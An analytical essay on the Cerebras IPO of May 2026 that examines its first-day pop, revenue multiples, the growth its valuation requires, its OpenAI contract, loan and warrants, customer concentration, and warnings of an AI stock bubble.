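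The evidence for Baron's version is mixed. Chris Muscarella and Michael Vetsuypens found in *A Simple Test of Baron's Model of IPO Underpricing* (1989) that investment banks also underpriced their own shares when they went public, even though they could not be exploiting a less-informed client. Cerebras also rose more than twice as much as the 31.5% average for the 162 venture-backed IPOs that Morgan Stanley led from 2012 to 2021. The bank clearly had an incentive to price low, but no public document shows how much this affected the $185 price.

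All of these theories assume that the first market price is roughly right and try to explain why the offer price was below it. *Hot Markets, Investor Sentiment, and IPO Pricing* (2006), by Alexander Ljungqvist, Vikram Nanda and Rajdeep Singh, allows for a market price that is too high. In its model, some buyers are overexcited, but selling them every share at once would exhaust their demand. The company therefore sells to ordinary institutions, which resell the shares gradually. The institutions want a discount because the excitement might end before they have finished selling.

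Several facts about the debut fit this model. Morningstar pointed to the enthusiasm of retail investors (individuals trading for themselves). Hours before trading began, contracts for betting on the share price on Hyperliquid, a crypto exchange, implied about $277, according to Stocktwits' *Cerebras IPO Blew Past Every Estimate*. In *Investor Sentiment and Pre-IPO Markets* (2006), Francesca Cornelli, David Goldreich and Ljungqvist found that high prices in similar early trading in Europe tended to precede high first-day prices, which later fell back.

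The most plausible reading combines these accounts. Bookbuilding and the banks' incentives explain why the offer price stopped at $185 even though orders pointed to a higher price, but they explain the $350 opening much less well. Cerebras's business had not changed overnight. The shares probably opened that high because different buyers were eagerly competing for a small number of them.

### What a 68% return shows about a bubble

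Ritter's averages put the first day in context.

| Period | All US IPOs | Technology IPOs |
|---|---|---|
| 1980–2025 | 19.0% | 31.2% |
| 1999 | 71.2% | 86.7% |
| 2000 | 56.3% | 69.2% |
| 2020 | 41.6% | 62.6% |
| 2025 | 29.3% | 33.4% |

Cerebras's 68% gain was more than three times the long-run average and about the same as the average for technology IPOs in 2000, the year the dot-com bubble burst. Companies with large sales usually rise less, so 68% was high for a company with Cerebras's revenue, even by the standards of the dot-com years. Its 2025 revenue was close to $500 million, the line between Ritter's two largest groups. In 1999 and 2000, companies in the group below that line rose 46.7% on average, and those in the group above it rose 17.2%.

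The first-day return is a flawed test for a bubble because it depends as much on the offer price as on the market price. With the same close of $311.07, an offer price of $120 would have produced a return of 159%, and an offer price of $311 would have produced almost none. The shares would have been just as overpriced, or just as fairly priced, in both cases. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, ended its first day in 2025 roughly flat, according to IB Interview Questions, a study guide for would-be bankers. That result doesn't show that investors were calm about AI that year.

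First-day returns across many companies are better evidence than one company's return, because one bank's cautious pricing affects them less. In 1999, 115 US IPOs doubled in price on their first day, and another 78 did in 2000. Only five did in 2025. Even a high average return is ambiguous, because it can mean that banks have become more cautious or that newly listed companies have become riskier and harder to value.

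Within ten days, investors and banks treated about $120, then $185, then $350 as a reasonable price for the same share, though no news about the business was large enough to explain the changes. This is a sign of great uncertainty and eager buyers, which are common in bubbles but also when a company with real prospects is hard to value. Garfinkle (2026), writing in Fortune's newsletter the day after the debut, called the numbers dazzling but said they "aren't the real test".

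## Revenue multiples and the growth they assume

In May 2026, commentators published trailing revenue multiples for Cerebras ranging from 111 to 206. All of them used its 2025 revenue of $510.0 million, so the multiples differ only because of the share prices and share counts used.

### How the published multiples arise

On the evening of the debut, Jim Cramer, host of the investing program Mad Money, said Cerebras was worth about $56.6 billion fully diluted at the offer price, or 111 times sales. At the $311 close, he said, it traded at 187 times sales, according to Insider Monkey's *Jim Cramer on Cerebras*. The Wall Street Journal put the multiple at the same close at 134, the Miami Herald's *Cerebras stock faces 10% drop reality check after massive IPO debut* reported. *Cerebras IPO* (2026), a commentary published on the afternoon of the debut, calculated a multiple of 206 from the $350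 opening price.

| Share price | Shares counted | Market value | Multiple of 2025 revenue | Source of the multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $185.00 (offer price) | fully diluted | $56.6 billion | 111 | Cramer |
| $311.07 (first close) | outstanding | $68.3 billion | 134 | The Wall Street Journal |
| $311.07 (first close) | fully diluted | $95.2 billion | 187 | Cramer |
| $350.00 (first trade) | about 300 million | $105.1 billion | 206 | *Cerebras IPO* |
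| $350.00 (first trade) | fully diluted | $106.8 billion | 209 | Reuters' valuation divided by revenue |

The share counts behind the multiples of 134 and 206 are inferred from the multiples themselves. The Journal's figure fits the 219.6 million outstanding shares that include the underwriters' option. Without the option, the multiple is 131, which matches SiliconANGLE's $67 billion valuation. The Miami Herald gave a multiple of roughly 130 at "peak pricing", but that figure reflects the closing price. At the day's high, outstanding shares alone were worth 163 times revenue. The lowest multiple, 78, uses outstanding shares at the offer price.

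### Nvidia and AMD on the same basis

CNBC reported Cramer's multiple of 187 alongside the trailing multiples of three larger chipmakers at that day's prices. Nvidia traded at about 26 times sales, AMD at 21 and Broadcom at 33. On these figures, Cerebras's multiple was seven times Nvidia's, but the 187 is fully diluted, while the multiples quoted for established companies normally are not. The Journal made a fairer comparison by counting only outstanding shares, and found that Cerebras's multiple was about five times Nvidia's.

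Forward multiples give almost the same ratio. A few days after the IPO, Barchart assumed that Cerebras would grow 76% again in 2026, to about $900 million of revenue. Its market value of $63 billion, again based on outstanding shares, was 70 times that revenue, compared with forward multiples of 14.4 for Nvidia and 13.9 for AMD.

Revenue multiples don't account for differences in gross margin, the fraction of revenue left after the direct costs of what a company sells. Cerebras's gross margin was 39% in 2025, while Nvidia's is a little over 70%, so each dollar of Nvidia's sales leaves almost twice as much for research, staff and profit. Cerebras's market value was about 343 times its gross profit and Nvidia's about 37 times, which made Cerebras about nine times as expensive on this measure.

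Cerebras's margin was also falling. According to its prospectus, the margin was 42% in 2024. The hardware margin rose from 35% to 43% in 2025, but the margin on cloud and other services fell from 61% to 30% as revenue from them nearly doubled. Cerebras has to provide data centers for cloud customers, which it didn't have to do when it only sold machines. It also has to supply OpenAI's capacity from data centers, so much of its expected growth will probably come from the less profitable side of the business.

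Faster growth is the usual reason to pay a higher multiple, and Cramer doubted that Cerebras was growing fast enough. He pointed out that its 76% growth was not very different from Nvidia's 65%. If both companies kept growing at those rates and their market values stayed the same, Cerebras's multiple would take about 25 years to fall to Nvidia's.

That comparison is too hard on Cerebras, because Nvidia is far too large to keep growing at 65%. The Miami Herald reported Nvidia's revenue as $62.3 billion without mentioning that this was for a single quarter, and that quarter's revenue alone was more than 120 times Cerebras's sales for all of 2025. Five more years of 65% growth would take Nvidia's annual revenue past $2 trillion. If Nvidia slowed to 20% while Cerebras continued at 76%, the two multiples would be equal in a little over four years. The case for Cerebras's higher multiple therefore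 depends on how long its growth lasts, and one year's growth rate is weak evidence about that.

### Why profit was no help

Cerebras's 2025 net income of $237.8 million depended on a one-time, non-cash gain of $363.3 million on a forward contract, which *Cerebras IPO* linked to G42. Such a contract commits a company to issue shares later on terms fixed in advance, so the company's liability grows as the shares become more valuable. Cerebras booked a $401.3 million loss on the contract in 2024. In 2025 the liability was gone, and Cerebras booked the gain, which nearly offset the earlier loss.

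Without the gain, Cerebras would have lost $125.5 million in 2025. Its operating loss grew from $101.4 million in 2024 to $145.9 million, but fell from 35% to 29% of revenue.

The prospectus gives four figures for Cerebras's 2025 earnings per share, from $0.42 to $1.64, depending on which shares count and whether the cost of the staff awards that vested at the IPO is included. The share price at the first close was 741, 648, 225 or 190 times earnings, depending on the figure used. All four figures include the gain on the forward contract. Cerebras's own adjusted result excludes that gain and is a loss, so no earnings multiple can be calculated from it.

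### The revenue a price requires

A revenue multiple is easier to judge after converting it into a forecast. Suppose an investor buys at today's market value, wants a certain return each year, and expects the company to trade at a lower revenue multiple when it is time to sell. The revenue the company must have by then is:

required revenue = market value × (1 + required return)^years ÷ later multiple

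Cerebras had a fully diluted value of $95 billion at the first close. For investors who bought at that price to earn 15% a year for five years, the market value would have to grow to $191 billion. If the company were then valued at 20 times revenue, it would need about $9.6 billion of revenue. That is almost 19 times the 2025 figure and requires growth of 80% a year.

Each input is a judgment. US shares have returned roughly 10% a year over the long run, and 15% allows for the extra risk of a young company with few customers. A later multiple of 20 is generous. At Cerebras's current 39% gross margin, 20 times revenue would be about 51 times gross profit, before paying for research, sales staff and taxes. If Cerebras kept a quarter of its revenue as profit, 20 times revenue would be 80 times profit. A buyer at that price would still have to expect fast growth after 2031.

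The table changes one input at a time.

| Case | Revenue required | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | $9.6 billion | 80% |
| Market value of $56.4 billion (offer price) | $5.7 billion | 62% |
| Market value of $106.75 billion (first trade) | $10.7 billion | 84% |
| Return of 10% | $7.6 billion | 72% |
| Return of 20% | $11.8 billion | 88% |
| Three years | $7.2 billion | 142% |
| Ten years | $19.2 billion | 44% |
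| Later multiple of 10 | $19.1 billion | 106% |
| Later multiple of 30 | $6.4 billion | 66% |
| 46.2 million more shares | $11.0 billion | 85% |

The required growth rate depends heavily on the later multiple, which is the hardest input to predict. A longer period lowers the yearly rate, but the ten-year case assumes investors would still pay 20 times revenue for a company with $19 billion of sales. Even an investor content to sell at the same $95 billion market value in five years would need revenue to grow by 56% a year.

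The base case slightly overstates the growth needed. It treats 2025 as the starting point, but an investor who bought in May 2026 and sold in May 2031 would look at revenue for the twelve months before the sale. That gives revenue almost five and a half years to grow and lowers the required annual rate to about 73%.

If the share count rises, however, the company's total value must grow faster than its share price. The last row of the table assumes that Cerebras issues all 46.2 million shares it had reserved for its staff, which would add about 15% to the share count over five years, or nearly 3% a year. The reserve also increases automatically every year, so Cerebras could issue more. Shares sold for cash do less harm because the company can invest the money, but it must earn a good return on it.

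Cerebras calculated that it would have had $5.7 billion in cash if the IPO had taken place at the end of 2025, excluding the underwriters' option. Subtracting this cash from the $95 billion valuation only lowers the trailing multiple from about 186 to 175 and the required growth from 80% to 77%, and Cerebras planned to spend much of it.

These numbers support Cramer's criticism fairly well. He liked the company and its technology, but said that buyers at the close were "basically expecting revenue to be several multiples of what it is". He called this a leap of faith and told viewers to wait for a large fall in the price. The increase is 19-fold, so "several multiples" is if anything an understatement. He was less careful about the balance sheet. CNBC reported that the losses worried him little, partly because Cerebras had no debt, but OpenAI had lent it $1.0 billion at 6% interest. The loan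 is small compared with a $95 billion valuation, but it was almost twice Cerebras's yearly revenue.

### The forward multiple of 57

*Cerebras IPO* also calculated a forward multiple of about 57 at the $350 opening price. Cerebras had a backlog of $24.6 billion in contracted revenue it had not yet earned. Management expected to earn 15% of this, or $3.69 billion, in 2026 and 2027 together. That is an average of about $1.85 billion a year, and the valuation of $105 billion is about 57 times that amount.

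The even split is the weakest assumption. A company adding data centers quickly should bring in much more revenue in the second year than in the first. If revenue doubled between 2026 and 2027, the $3.69 billion would split into $1.23 billion in 2026 and $2.46 billion in 2027. The forward multiple would then be 85 for 2026 and 43 for 2027. The multiple of 57 uses the average revenue of the two years, so it is hard to compare with another company's multiple based on a one-year forecast.

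The commentary also assumed that Cerebras would earn nothing from new contracts, so its multiple is too high if the company keeps winning customers. The multiple is too low if data centers open late, because the commentary assumed that Cerebras would deliver everything on schedule.

The commentary compared its multiple of 57 for Cerebras with a forward multiple of roughly 20 for Nvidia. A few days later, Barchart gave Nvidia a multiple of 14.4. The two probably used forecasts for different years. Their multiples for Cerebras, 57 and 70, look similar only by coincidence, because they use different market values and revenue forecasts. Dividing Barchart's market value of $63 billion by the commentary's backlog-based revenue gives 34, and dividing the commentary's $105 billion by Barchart's revenue forecast of $900 million gives 117. The forward multiple for Cerebras in May 2026 could therefore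 be anywhere from 34 to 117, depending on which published figures one uses.

### How often companies grow that fast

One way to judge a growth forecast is to compare it with base rates, meaning how often similar companies have grown that fast. *The Impact of Intangibles on Base Rates* (Mauboussin and Callahan, 2021) measured sales growth among companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of US shares, from 1984 to 2020. Technology companies that started with less than $1 billion of sales had median growth of 9.4% a year over five years.

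The average for this group was 10.5% and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely results vary, was 17.5 percentage points. Growth of 80% a year is about four standard deviations above the average. If growth rates followed a bell curve, about one five-year period in 25,000 would reach it, though very fast growth is more common than a bell curve predicts. But the group includes companies with sales of only a few million dollars, which can multiply their revenue more easily than a company that already sells $510 million a year. It also leaves out companies that stopped reporting sales within five years, for example because they had failed.

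Larger companies have grown that fast even less often. *Bayes and Base Rates* (Mauboussin and Callahan, 2026) studied US public companies from 1950 to 2024. Those that started with $2 billion to $5 billion of sales grew by 7.0% a year on average over the next five years, and only about one in a thousand grew by 55% to 60% a year. No company that started with $5.6 billion or more reached 75%.

Cerebras starts well below those sizes, but it would have to grow through them. If its revenue reached $2.46 billion in 2027, as in the example above, it would still need to grow by 57% a year for three more years to reach $9.6 billion. That is easier than five years of such growth, but even if signed contracts secured the 2027 revenue, few companies of that size have grown that fast for three years.

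Companies can grow faster than base rates suggest, including in AI chips. In 2016, when Amazon had sales of $136 billion, one analyst forecast that they would grow by about 16% a year. No company with sales of $100 billion or more had ever grown that fast for as long as the forecast covered, but Amazon grew by about 25% a year until 2022. Nvidia started with more than 30 times Cerebras's revenue and grew by 67% a year, from about $17 billion in its 2021 fiscal year to about $216 billion in 2026. But people remember Amazon and Nvidia because they were exceptions, so their growth doesn't show that a particular company is likely to do the same. Morgan Stanley, where Mauboussin and Callahan work, wrote in the summary of a follow-up report that most of the all-time leaders in sales growth got there by buying other companies. If Cerebras did the same and paid in shares, it would need more revenue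 to justify today's share price.

Signed contracts are a good reason to expect more of Cerebras than of a typical company. Mauboussin and Callahan recommend starting from the base rate and then adjusting it for new evidence, following Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating probabilities. As an invented example, suppose that 1% of comparable companies grow by 80% a year, and that a huge backlog is 20 times as common among them as among the rest. The chance for a company with such a backlog is then:

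0.01 × 20 ÷ (0.01 × 20 + 0.99 × 1) ≈ 17%

The backlog makes the forecast much more likely to be met, but it will still probably be missed. How much the backlog should raise the odds depends on how reliable the contracts are. The study discusses this question for Oracle, which used its signed contracts to forecast that cloud revenue would grow from $10 billion to $166 billion in five years. The study accepts that the contracts justify a higher probability than the base rate, but warns about financing costs, construction delays and customers that might not pay.

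Cerebras faces all three risks, and the last is closely tied to OpenAI. In the fall of 2025, OpenAI forecast that its revenue would rise from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $145 billion in 2029, growth of 108% a year. Mauboussin and Callahan found no public company of similar starting size that had grown that fast for five years. Rapid adoption of ChatGPT and revenue of about $13 billion in 2025 made the forecast more believable than the base rate alone did. But if OpenAI falls far short of it, Cerebras's largest contract becomes less secure.

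## How far signed contracts support the valuation

Investors who defended the share price argued that Cerebras already had much of its growth under contract. The company had $24.6 billion of backlog at the end of 2025, about 48 times that year's revenue, and Andrew Feldman called the demand "not speculative". In December 2025, OpenAI committed to buy 750 megawatts of computing capacity (AI suppliers often measure large orders by the electricity the machines can draw). Cerebras values that agreement at more than $20 billion, at least four-fifths of the backlog.

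OpenAI also has an option on another 1,250 megawatts, for delivery by the end of 2030. At the same price per megawatt, the option would bring in about $33 billion. The backlog can't include the option, because $33 billion is more than the entire backlog.

The backlog is a strong reason to expect growth, but it supports the valuation less well because much of the revenue will go on costs. At the 2025 gross margin of 39%, its $24.6 billion of revenue would leave $9.6 billion of gross profit, spread over many years, and Cerebras would still have to pay for research, sales and administration. That gross profit equals 17% of the $56.4 billion fully diluted value at the offer price and 10% of the $95 billion value at the first close. Cerebras's long-term target is a gross margin of at least 60%, according to Zhitong Finance's *Cerebras Systems (CBRS.US) Q2 Conference Call*. A 60% margin would raise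 the gross profit to $14.8 billion, which is still only 26% of the value at the offer price. Buyers in May were therefore paying mostly for contracts not yet signed.

### From backlog to revenue

Cerebras usually records a hardware sale when the machines ship or arrive. It records revenue from dedicated cloud capacity over the contract term, which starts only once the capacity is running. These cloud contracts are generally take-or-pay, meaning the customer pays even for capacity it doesn't use.

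OpenAI's 750 megawatts will come in batches between 2026 and 2028. Each batch has a term of three or four years, which OpenAI can extend to five. Claw Times, citing CNBC, reported that Cerebras expected to earn only 15% of its backlog, or $3.7 billion, in 2026 and 2027 combined. The long schedule helps explain why the other $20.9 billion would come later.

The table gives a simplified schedule for the OpenAI contract, assuming that Cerebras delivers 250 megawatts at the end of each year from 2026 to 2028 and that OpenAI pays a total of $20 billion, at the same yearly rate for each megawatt.

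| Year | Revenue with four-year terms | Revenue with three-year terms |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $1.7 billion | $2.2 billion |
| 2028 | $3.3 billion | $4.4 billion |
| 2029 | $5.0 billion | $6.7 billion |
| 2030 | $5.0 billion | $4.4 billion |
| 2031 | $3.3 billion | $2.2 billion |
| 2032 | $1.7 billion | none |

In the base case calculated earlier, Cerebras needed about $9.6 billion of revenue to return 15% a year for five years to investors who bought at the first close, and $5.7 billion for those who bought at the offer price. The OpenAI contract could supply most of the $5.7 billion in 2029 or 2030, but by 2031 the first batches would be expiring. If OpenAI extended every batch to five years, revenue could stay near $5 billion through 2031. Even then, few investors would pay 20 times revenue for a company whose main contract was about to run out. The valuation therefore depends on extensions,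 OpenAI's option and new customers.

Cerebras's plans for 2026 and 2027 stayed close to the original schedule. In its second-quarter results, Cerebras (2026) forecast core revenue of $880 million to $890 million for 2026 and planned to "more than triple revenue in 2027". That implies at least $3.5 billion over the two years, close to the $3.7 billion it had expected from the backlog alone. The two totals are not fully comparable, since core revenue leaves out some data center payments and adds back the cost of customer warrants. Still, the small gap between them suggests that Cerebras had not yet found a large new source of growth.

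### What Cerebras has to build first

To deliver the OpenAI capacity, Cerebras needs wafers from the chip manufacturer TSMC, factories to assemble the machines and data centers to run them. In August it reported that it had secured enough wafers for continued growth and expected to increase manufacturing capacity more than tenfold in 2026. According to the prospectus, however, Cerebras buys most components and manufacturing through individual purchase orders, without long-term guarantees of supply, so both the wafer supply and the expansion could still fall short.

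Data centers are the main bottleneck. By August, Cerebras had more than 600 megawatts running or under contract for delivery by the end of 2027. Feldman told analysts that the company had secured this capacity within seven months, at sites in the United States, Canada, France, Finland and Norway, according to Zhitong Finance. By November the total had risen to 700 megawatts, less than the 750 megawatts promised to OpenAI alone, although Cerebras has until 2028 to deliver the last of them. Part of the space must also serve other cloud customers. Cerebras earns nothing from a leased building until it has power, cooling and working machines, so capacity already running would be a better measure of progress, but the company did not publish that figure with its August results.

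Many data centers need extensive rebuilding before they can run Cerebras's liquid-cooled machines. In its prospectus, Cerebras warns that many developers lack experience with such projects, and that some of its own providers have already proved unsatisfactory and been involved in costly disputes with it. Cerebras also says it has limited experience choosing and running data centers.

Money was a smaller problem after the IPO. Cerebras spent $549 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, but it ended June with $8.6 billion in cash and short-term investments. Its largest customer also reimburses much of the cost of fitting out data centers. Larger orders could still require more money. *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock* (Wheatley, 2026) reported that in November Cerebras was again considering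 how to finance its growth.

Feldman hoped to get more from each data center by dividing the work. In a system planned with the chipmaker AMD, GPUs would process the user's prompt and Cerebras's processors would generate the answer. Cerebras expects this to increase token output by up to five times. Feldman told analysts that the system would help Cerebras fulfill more of its backlog despite the shortage of space. That may be true for customers who pay by the token. OpenAI, however, is buying a set number of megawatts, so producing more tokens per megawatt would not necessarily reduce how many Cerebras has to build. Feldman declined to discuss how the new system would affect that contract.

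### What happens if Cerebras is late

OpenAI must pay for the committed capacity, but only if Cerebras delivers it on time and keeps it running. The agreement requires Cerebras to provide each batch by a set date, across a specified number of data centers, with a minimum amount at each site. If Cerebras misses the dates, or if its service fails often enough, OpenAI can terminate part or all of the agreement. Cerebras may also owe credits, refunds or damages.

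OpenAI would probably forgive a delay of a few months if it needed the capacity. But if it had run short of money or found a cheaper supplier, it might use this right to leave without breaking the contract. The shortage of data centers makes delays more likely, so the backlog is less secure than the phrase "take-or-pay" suggests.

The risk would then fall on Cerebras, because its data center leases run longer than its customer contracts and are hard to end early. If OpenAI left or chose not to renew, Cerebras would still owe rent and have to find other customers for the space. That might be easy and even profitable when computing capacity is scarce, but it would be harder in a downturn, when several AI companies could be trying to get rid of capacity at the same time.

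### OpenAI as customer, lender and shareholder

OpenAI also lent Cerebras about $1.0 billion in January 2026 to speed up manufacturing and data center work. The loan carries 6% interest, and Cerebras must repay it in equal installments over three years, starting once it has delivered the first 250 megawatts. It must repay the loan in full by 31 December 2032. Cerebras can also repay in computing capacity or hardware, in which case OpenAI waives the interest on the part repaid this way.

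The loan gives OpenAI extra power if the relationship fails. If the agreement ends for any reason other than a serious breach by OpenAI, Cerebras may have to repay the whole balance immediately. OpenAI can also take control of the account holding the loan money. Cerebras has $8.6 billion available and could survive an early demand for $1 billion, but the demand would come just as it lost its largest source of future revenue.

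OpenAI can also become a large shareholder through its warrant. It earned 4.5 million of the 33.4 million shares by making the loan, and it gets all of them only if it buys the full 2 gigawatts. The warrant expires in December 2035, or five business days after OpenAI has no purchase commitments or payments left.

The warrant made the loan expensive for Cerebras. The shares that OpenAI received for lending $1.0 billion were worth $366 million at the grant value of $82.02 a share, and $825 million at the offer price. Cerebras presumably accepted this because it was also securing a $20 billion sale to OpenAI, so the loan and the sale are best judged together.

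### How the warrant lowers revenue

Cerebras deducts the cost of a customer's warrant from revenue as it serves that customer. At the end of 2025, Cerebras expected about 18.8 million of the shares in OpenAI's warrant to vest, assuming the shares tied to deliveries are spread evenly over the 2 gigawatts. At $82.02 each, they cost $1.54 billion, or 7.7% of a $20 billion contract. If Cerebras spreads that cost in proportion to OpenAI's payments, it will report about $92 million of revenue for a quarter in which OpenAI pays $100 million.

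Cerebras's second-quarter results show the deduction across all its customers.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue under accounting rules | $180.1 million |
| Minus data center costs passed on to customers | $14.5 million |
| Plus warrant cost deducted from revenue | $44.3 million |
| Core revenue | $209.9 million |

Warrants reduced revenue by almost 20% from $224.4 million. OpenAI probably accounts for the smaller part of this reduction, because about $28.0 million came off hardware revenue and OpenAI mainly buys cloud capacity. The hardware deduction more likely comes from G42, which buys hardware and also received warrants. By the end of June, Cerebras had another $1.13 billion of customer warrants on its balance sheet, which it will deduct from revenue in later periods.

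In its first-quarter results, Cerebras (2026) said it adds back the warrant cost because the cost is non-cash, depends on a valuation, and does not reflect prices or volumes. This isn't convincing, because a customer who pays $100 and receives $8 of shares has paid a net price of $92, and the other shareholders bear the difference by owning less of the company. Core revenue is useful for estimating how much cash customers pay, but it overstates what the sales are worth to shareholders. Cerebras has a better case for leaving out the data center costs it passes on to customers, since it kept only about 3% of the revenue from them in the second quarter.

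### Whether circular deals inflate demand

Critics of AI financing argue that suppliers and customers are creating demand by funding each other. Suppose Marlow Kettles, the imaginary company from earlier, gives a hotel chain $5 million of shares in return for a $20 million order. The chain is in effect paying for a quarter of its kettles with Marlow's shares. If investors value Marlow on the full $20 million, they bid up its share price, which makes the chain's Marlow shares worth more and reduces the net cost of its kettles further. Marlow might win the order even if the chain had little use for the kettles.

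Cerebras's deal with OpenAI has some of this structure. The 18.8 million shares that come with the committed capacity were worth $3.5 billion at the offer price, or 17% of a $20 billion contract. At the first day's close they were worth $5.9 billion, or 29%. The rise in the share price therefore made OpenAI's purchase cheaper, as the critics describe.

But Cerebras is not funding most of OpenAI's purchases. OpenAI is lending money to Cerebras, not borrowing from it to buy its products. Even at the first day's closing share price, OpenAI would be paying about 70% of the contract from its own resources. The warrant also gives OpenAI little reason to buy capacity it doesn't need, because the shares tied to the optional 1.25 gigawatts were worth about $2.7 billion at the offer price, while the capacity would cost roughly $33 billion.

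Defenders of such deals reply that customers do use the computing capacity. Cerebras runs OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model when it launched, at 750 tokens per second, and a coding model called Codex-Spark at more than 1,000. The most persuasive evidence is that in the second quarter Cerebras leased back some of its own machines from customers to serve more users through its cloud, which lowered its core gross margin by about five percentage points. A company with idle machines would have no reason to do this. Cerebras's cloud revenue is weaker evidence, because take-or-pay customers owe the same amount even if they don't use their capacity.

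The capacity does seem to be in use, so the demand does not appear to be fictitious, but it may not last. OpenAI could use every machine and still earn too little from its own customers to pay for them. Its investors would then be funding part of Cerebras's revenue, and the contract would be only as secure as OpenAI's ability to raise more money.

### Whether OpenAI can pay

OpenAI's annualized revenue, its recent monthly revenue multiplied by twelve, was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026. It had hardly changed in two months, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). OpenAI responded that its revenue was "rapidly growing". The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) that OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, almost three times as much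 as a year earlier, but that it had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion.

Once all 750 megawatts are running, OpenAI would owe Cerebras about $5.0 billion to $6.7 billion a year, or 10% to 13% of OpenAI's annualized revenue in November. OpenAI could afford this if it had few other bills, but it has many and already spends about twice what it earns. Feldman told analysts that OpenAI was an important part of the business of every other company in the field, so if OpenAI has to cut back, Cerebras will be competing with larger suppliers for its money.

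Two flat months are not enough to show that OpenAI has stopped growing. Its revenue has also risen much faster than steady growth toward its 2025 forecast of $145 billion for 2029 would require. Reaching that figure would now take growth of about 53% a year from its November level, compared with about 83% a year from its 2025 revenue. But a longer pause would put Cerebras at risk, because OpenAI depends on investors to cover losses as large as its revenue, and most of its payments to Cerebras fall due after 2027.

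OpenAI may also keep the contract but decline to buy more. If growth slowed, it would have little reason to buy the optional 1.25 gigawatts, and the share price in May depended heavily on more orders like this.

### From two linked customers to one

Cerebras has depended on a few customers throughout its growth. In 2025, 62% of its revenue came from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and 24% from G42, both based in Abu Dhabi. The two are related parties under accounting rules, so one linked group supplied 86% of revenue. G42 alone had supplied 85% in 2024, so adding the university as a large customer did almost nothing to reduce this dependence.

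OpenAI is now becoming the large customer on which Cerebras depends. When a UBS analyst asked about this in August, Feldman replied that people had objected at each stage, first that Cerebras sold only to governments, then that it had a single large sovereign customer, and later that it had no large cloud company as a customer. He argued that each contract had helped Cerebras win the next. He expected OpenAI's share of revenue to fall over time but to remain large in 2027. His account is a fair argument that Cerebras can find new customers, but it is less reassuring about concentration, because each new customer was so large that Cerebras came to depend on it.

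Amazon was the first of three hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, to reach an agreement with Cerebras. In March 2026 the two signed a term sheet that was binding on prices, minimum capacity and a first multi-year lease. They had signed the full agreement by 23 June, according to MarketBeat's *Cerebras Systems Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Amazon will run the machines in its own data centers, which avoids Cerebras's worst bottleneck, and plans to offer them to customers through its Bedrock service in early 2027. The UBS analyst guessed that Amazon could bring in $1 billion or more that year, but Feldman did not confirm a number.

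Oracle followed, and Cerebras announced Microsoft as its third hyperscaler customer on 12 November. Feldman said details of the deal would come only in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft стала третьим клиентом-гиперскейлером Cerebras* (2026). He told CNBC that revenue from the deal could begin in the first quarter of that year, according to EconoTimes' *Cerebras Core Revenue Beats Forecasts as Microsoft Deal Could Add 2027 Sales* (2026).

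These deals had barely affected the backlog by November. It rose from $24.6 billion at the end of 2025 to $25.4 billion in June, and International Business Times' *Cerebras Stock Surges After Microsoft Deal* (2026) puts it at $26.1 billion in the third-quarter results. Backlog shrinks as Cerebras earns revenue, so new contracts must have added somewhat more than the $1.5 billion increase. Adding back all the revenue from those nine months gives about $2.1 billion, roughly a tenth of the OpenAI agreement.

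Wheatley took the slow growth as a sign that the new deals may be small. That is reasonable for Oracle's deal, but the slow growth is little evidence of the size of Microsoft's. Feldman said Cerebras and Microsoft had signed about a month before the announcement. That was after the quarter ended on 30 September, so the $26.1 billion should not include the Microsoft deal.

Amazon's deal may also be larger than the backlog suggests. Feldman said in August that the backlog included nothing from Amazon or any other hyperscaler, although Amazon had already committed to a lease. One possible reason is that US accounting rules treat lease income separately from the sales contracts counted in backlog. Another is that Amazon may pay partly according to how much its customers use, and Cerebras can't count usage that nobody has promised. In either case, the deal could produce substantial revenue without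 first appearing in the backlog, but investors would be much less certain of the amount.

The three deals have so far given Cerebras more possible sources of growth but have not reduced its dependence on OpenAI, which still accounted for roughly three-quarters of the backlog in November. The OpenAI agreement also bars Cerebras from selling certain products and services to some of OpenAI's named competitors, including some whose orders would be large enough to reduce that dependence.

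## Market sell signals and the warnings of an AI bubble

On 13 May 2026, the day before Cerebras shares began trading, the financial news site Benzinga ran a story headlined in part "Markets Are Flashing A Major Sell Signal". A sell signal is usually a reading of a market indicator that investors take as a reason to sell shares. Benzinga's *The Cerebras IPO Is Tomorrow* (2026) used the term for a set of observations about a fast rally, and named no indicator or threshold that the market had crossed.

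### What Benzinga measured

Benzinga's main evidence came from BullTheory, a market commentator. US shares had gained nearly $10 trillion in market value in 39 trading days. Their realized volatility, which measures how much prices actually move, was about seven times as high on days when the market rose as on days when it fell. Benzinga wrote that such an imbalance tends to appear "near exhaustion points", but it did not list past cases or say how often shares fell afterwards.

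The lopsided volatility is also mostly another measure of the $10 trillion gain, because any steep and steady rally has large gains and small losses. A market that rose by 0.91% on 20 days and fell by 0.13% on the other 19 would have exactly this imbalance, and it would gain 17%. The S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, had risen by about that much from its late-March low, according to the Miami Herald.

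Benzinga added that AI-related companies made up roughly 40% of the market's value and that the ten largest companies accounted for about 35% of the S&P 500. It also cited a survey reviewed by Arend Kapteyn, an economist at the bank UBS, in which 19% of companies reported successfully using AI at scale in March 2026, up from about 10% two years earlier. Benzinga described this as progress of 3% a year, but an increase of nine percentage points in two years is about 4.5 points a year. The survey is a reason to question whether customers will pay for all the computing capacity under construction, but it has little bearing on when to sell.

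### What Evercore meant by "feels like 1999"

Benzinga also quoted Evercore ISI, an investment research firm, as saying that the market's momentum "feels like 1999". Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI is eating the market and Wall Street strategists have bubble brain*, reported more of the remark, which Evercore's strategist Julian Emanuel made. Emanuel was talking about the rally since March, and about relatives, doctors and Uber drivers who had all started discussing AI shares.

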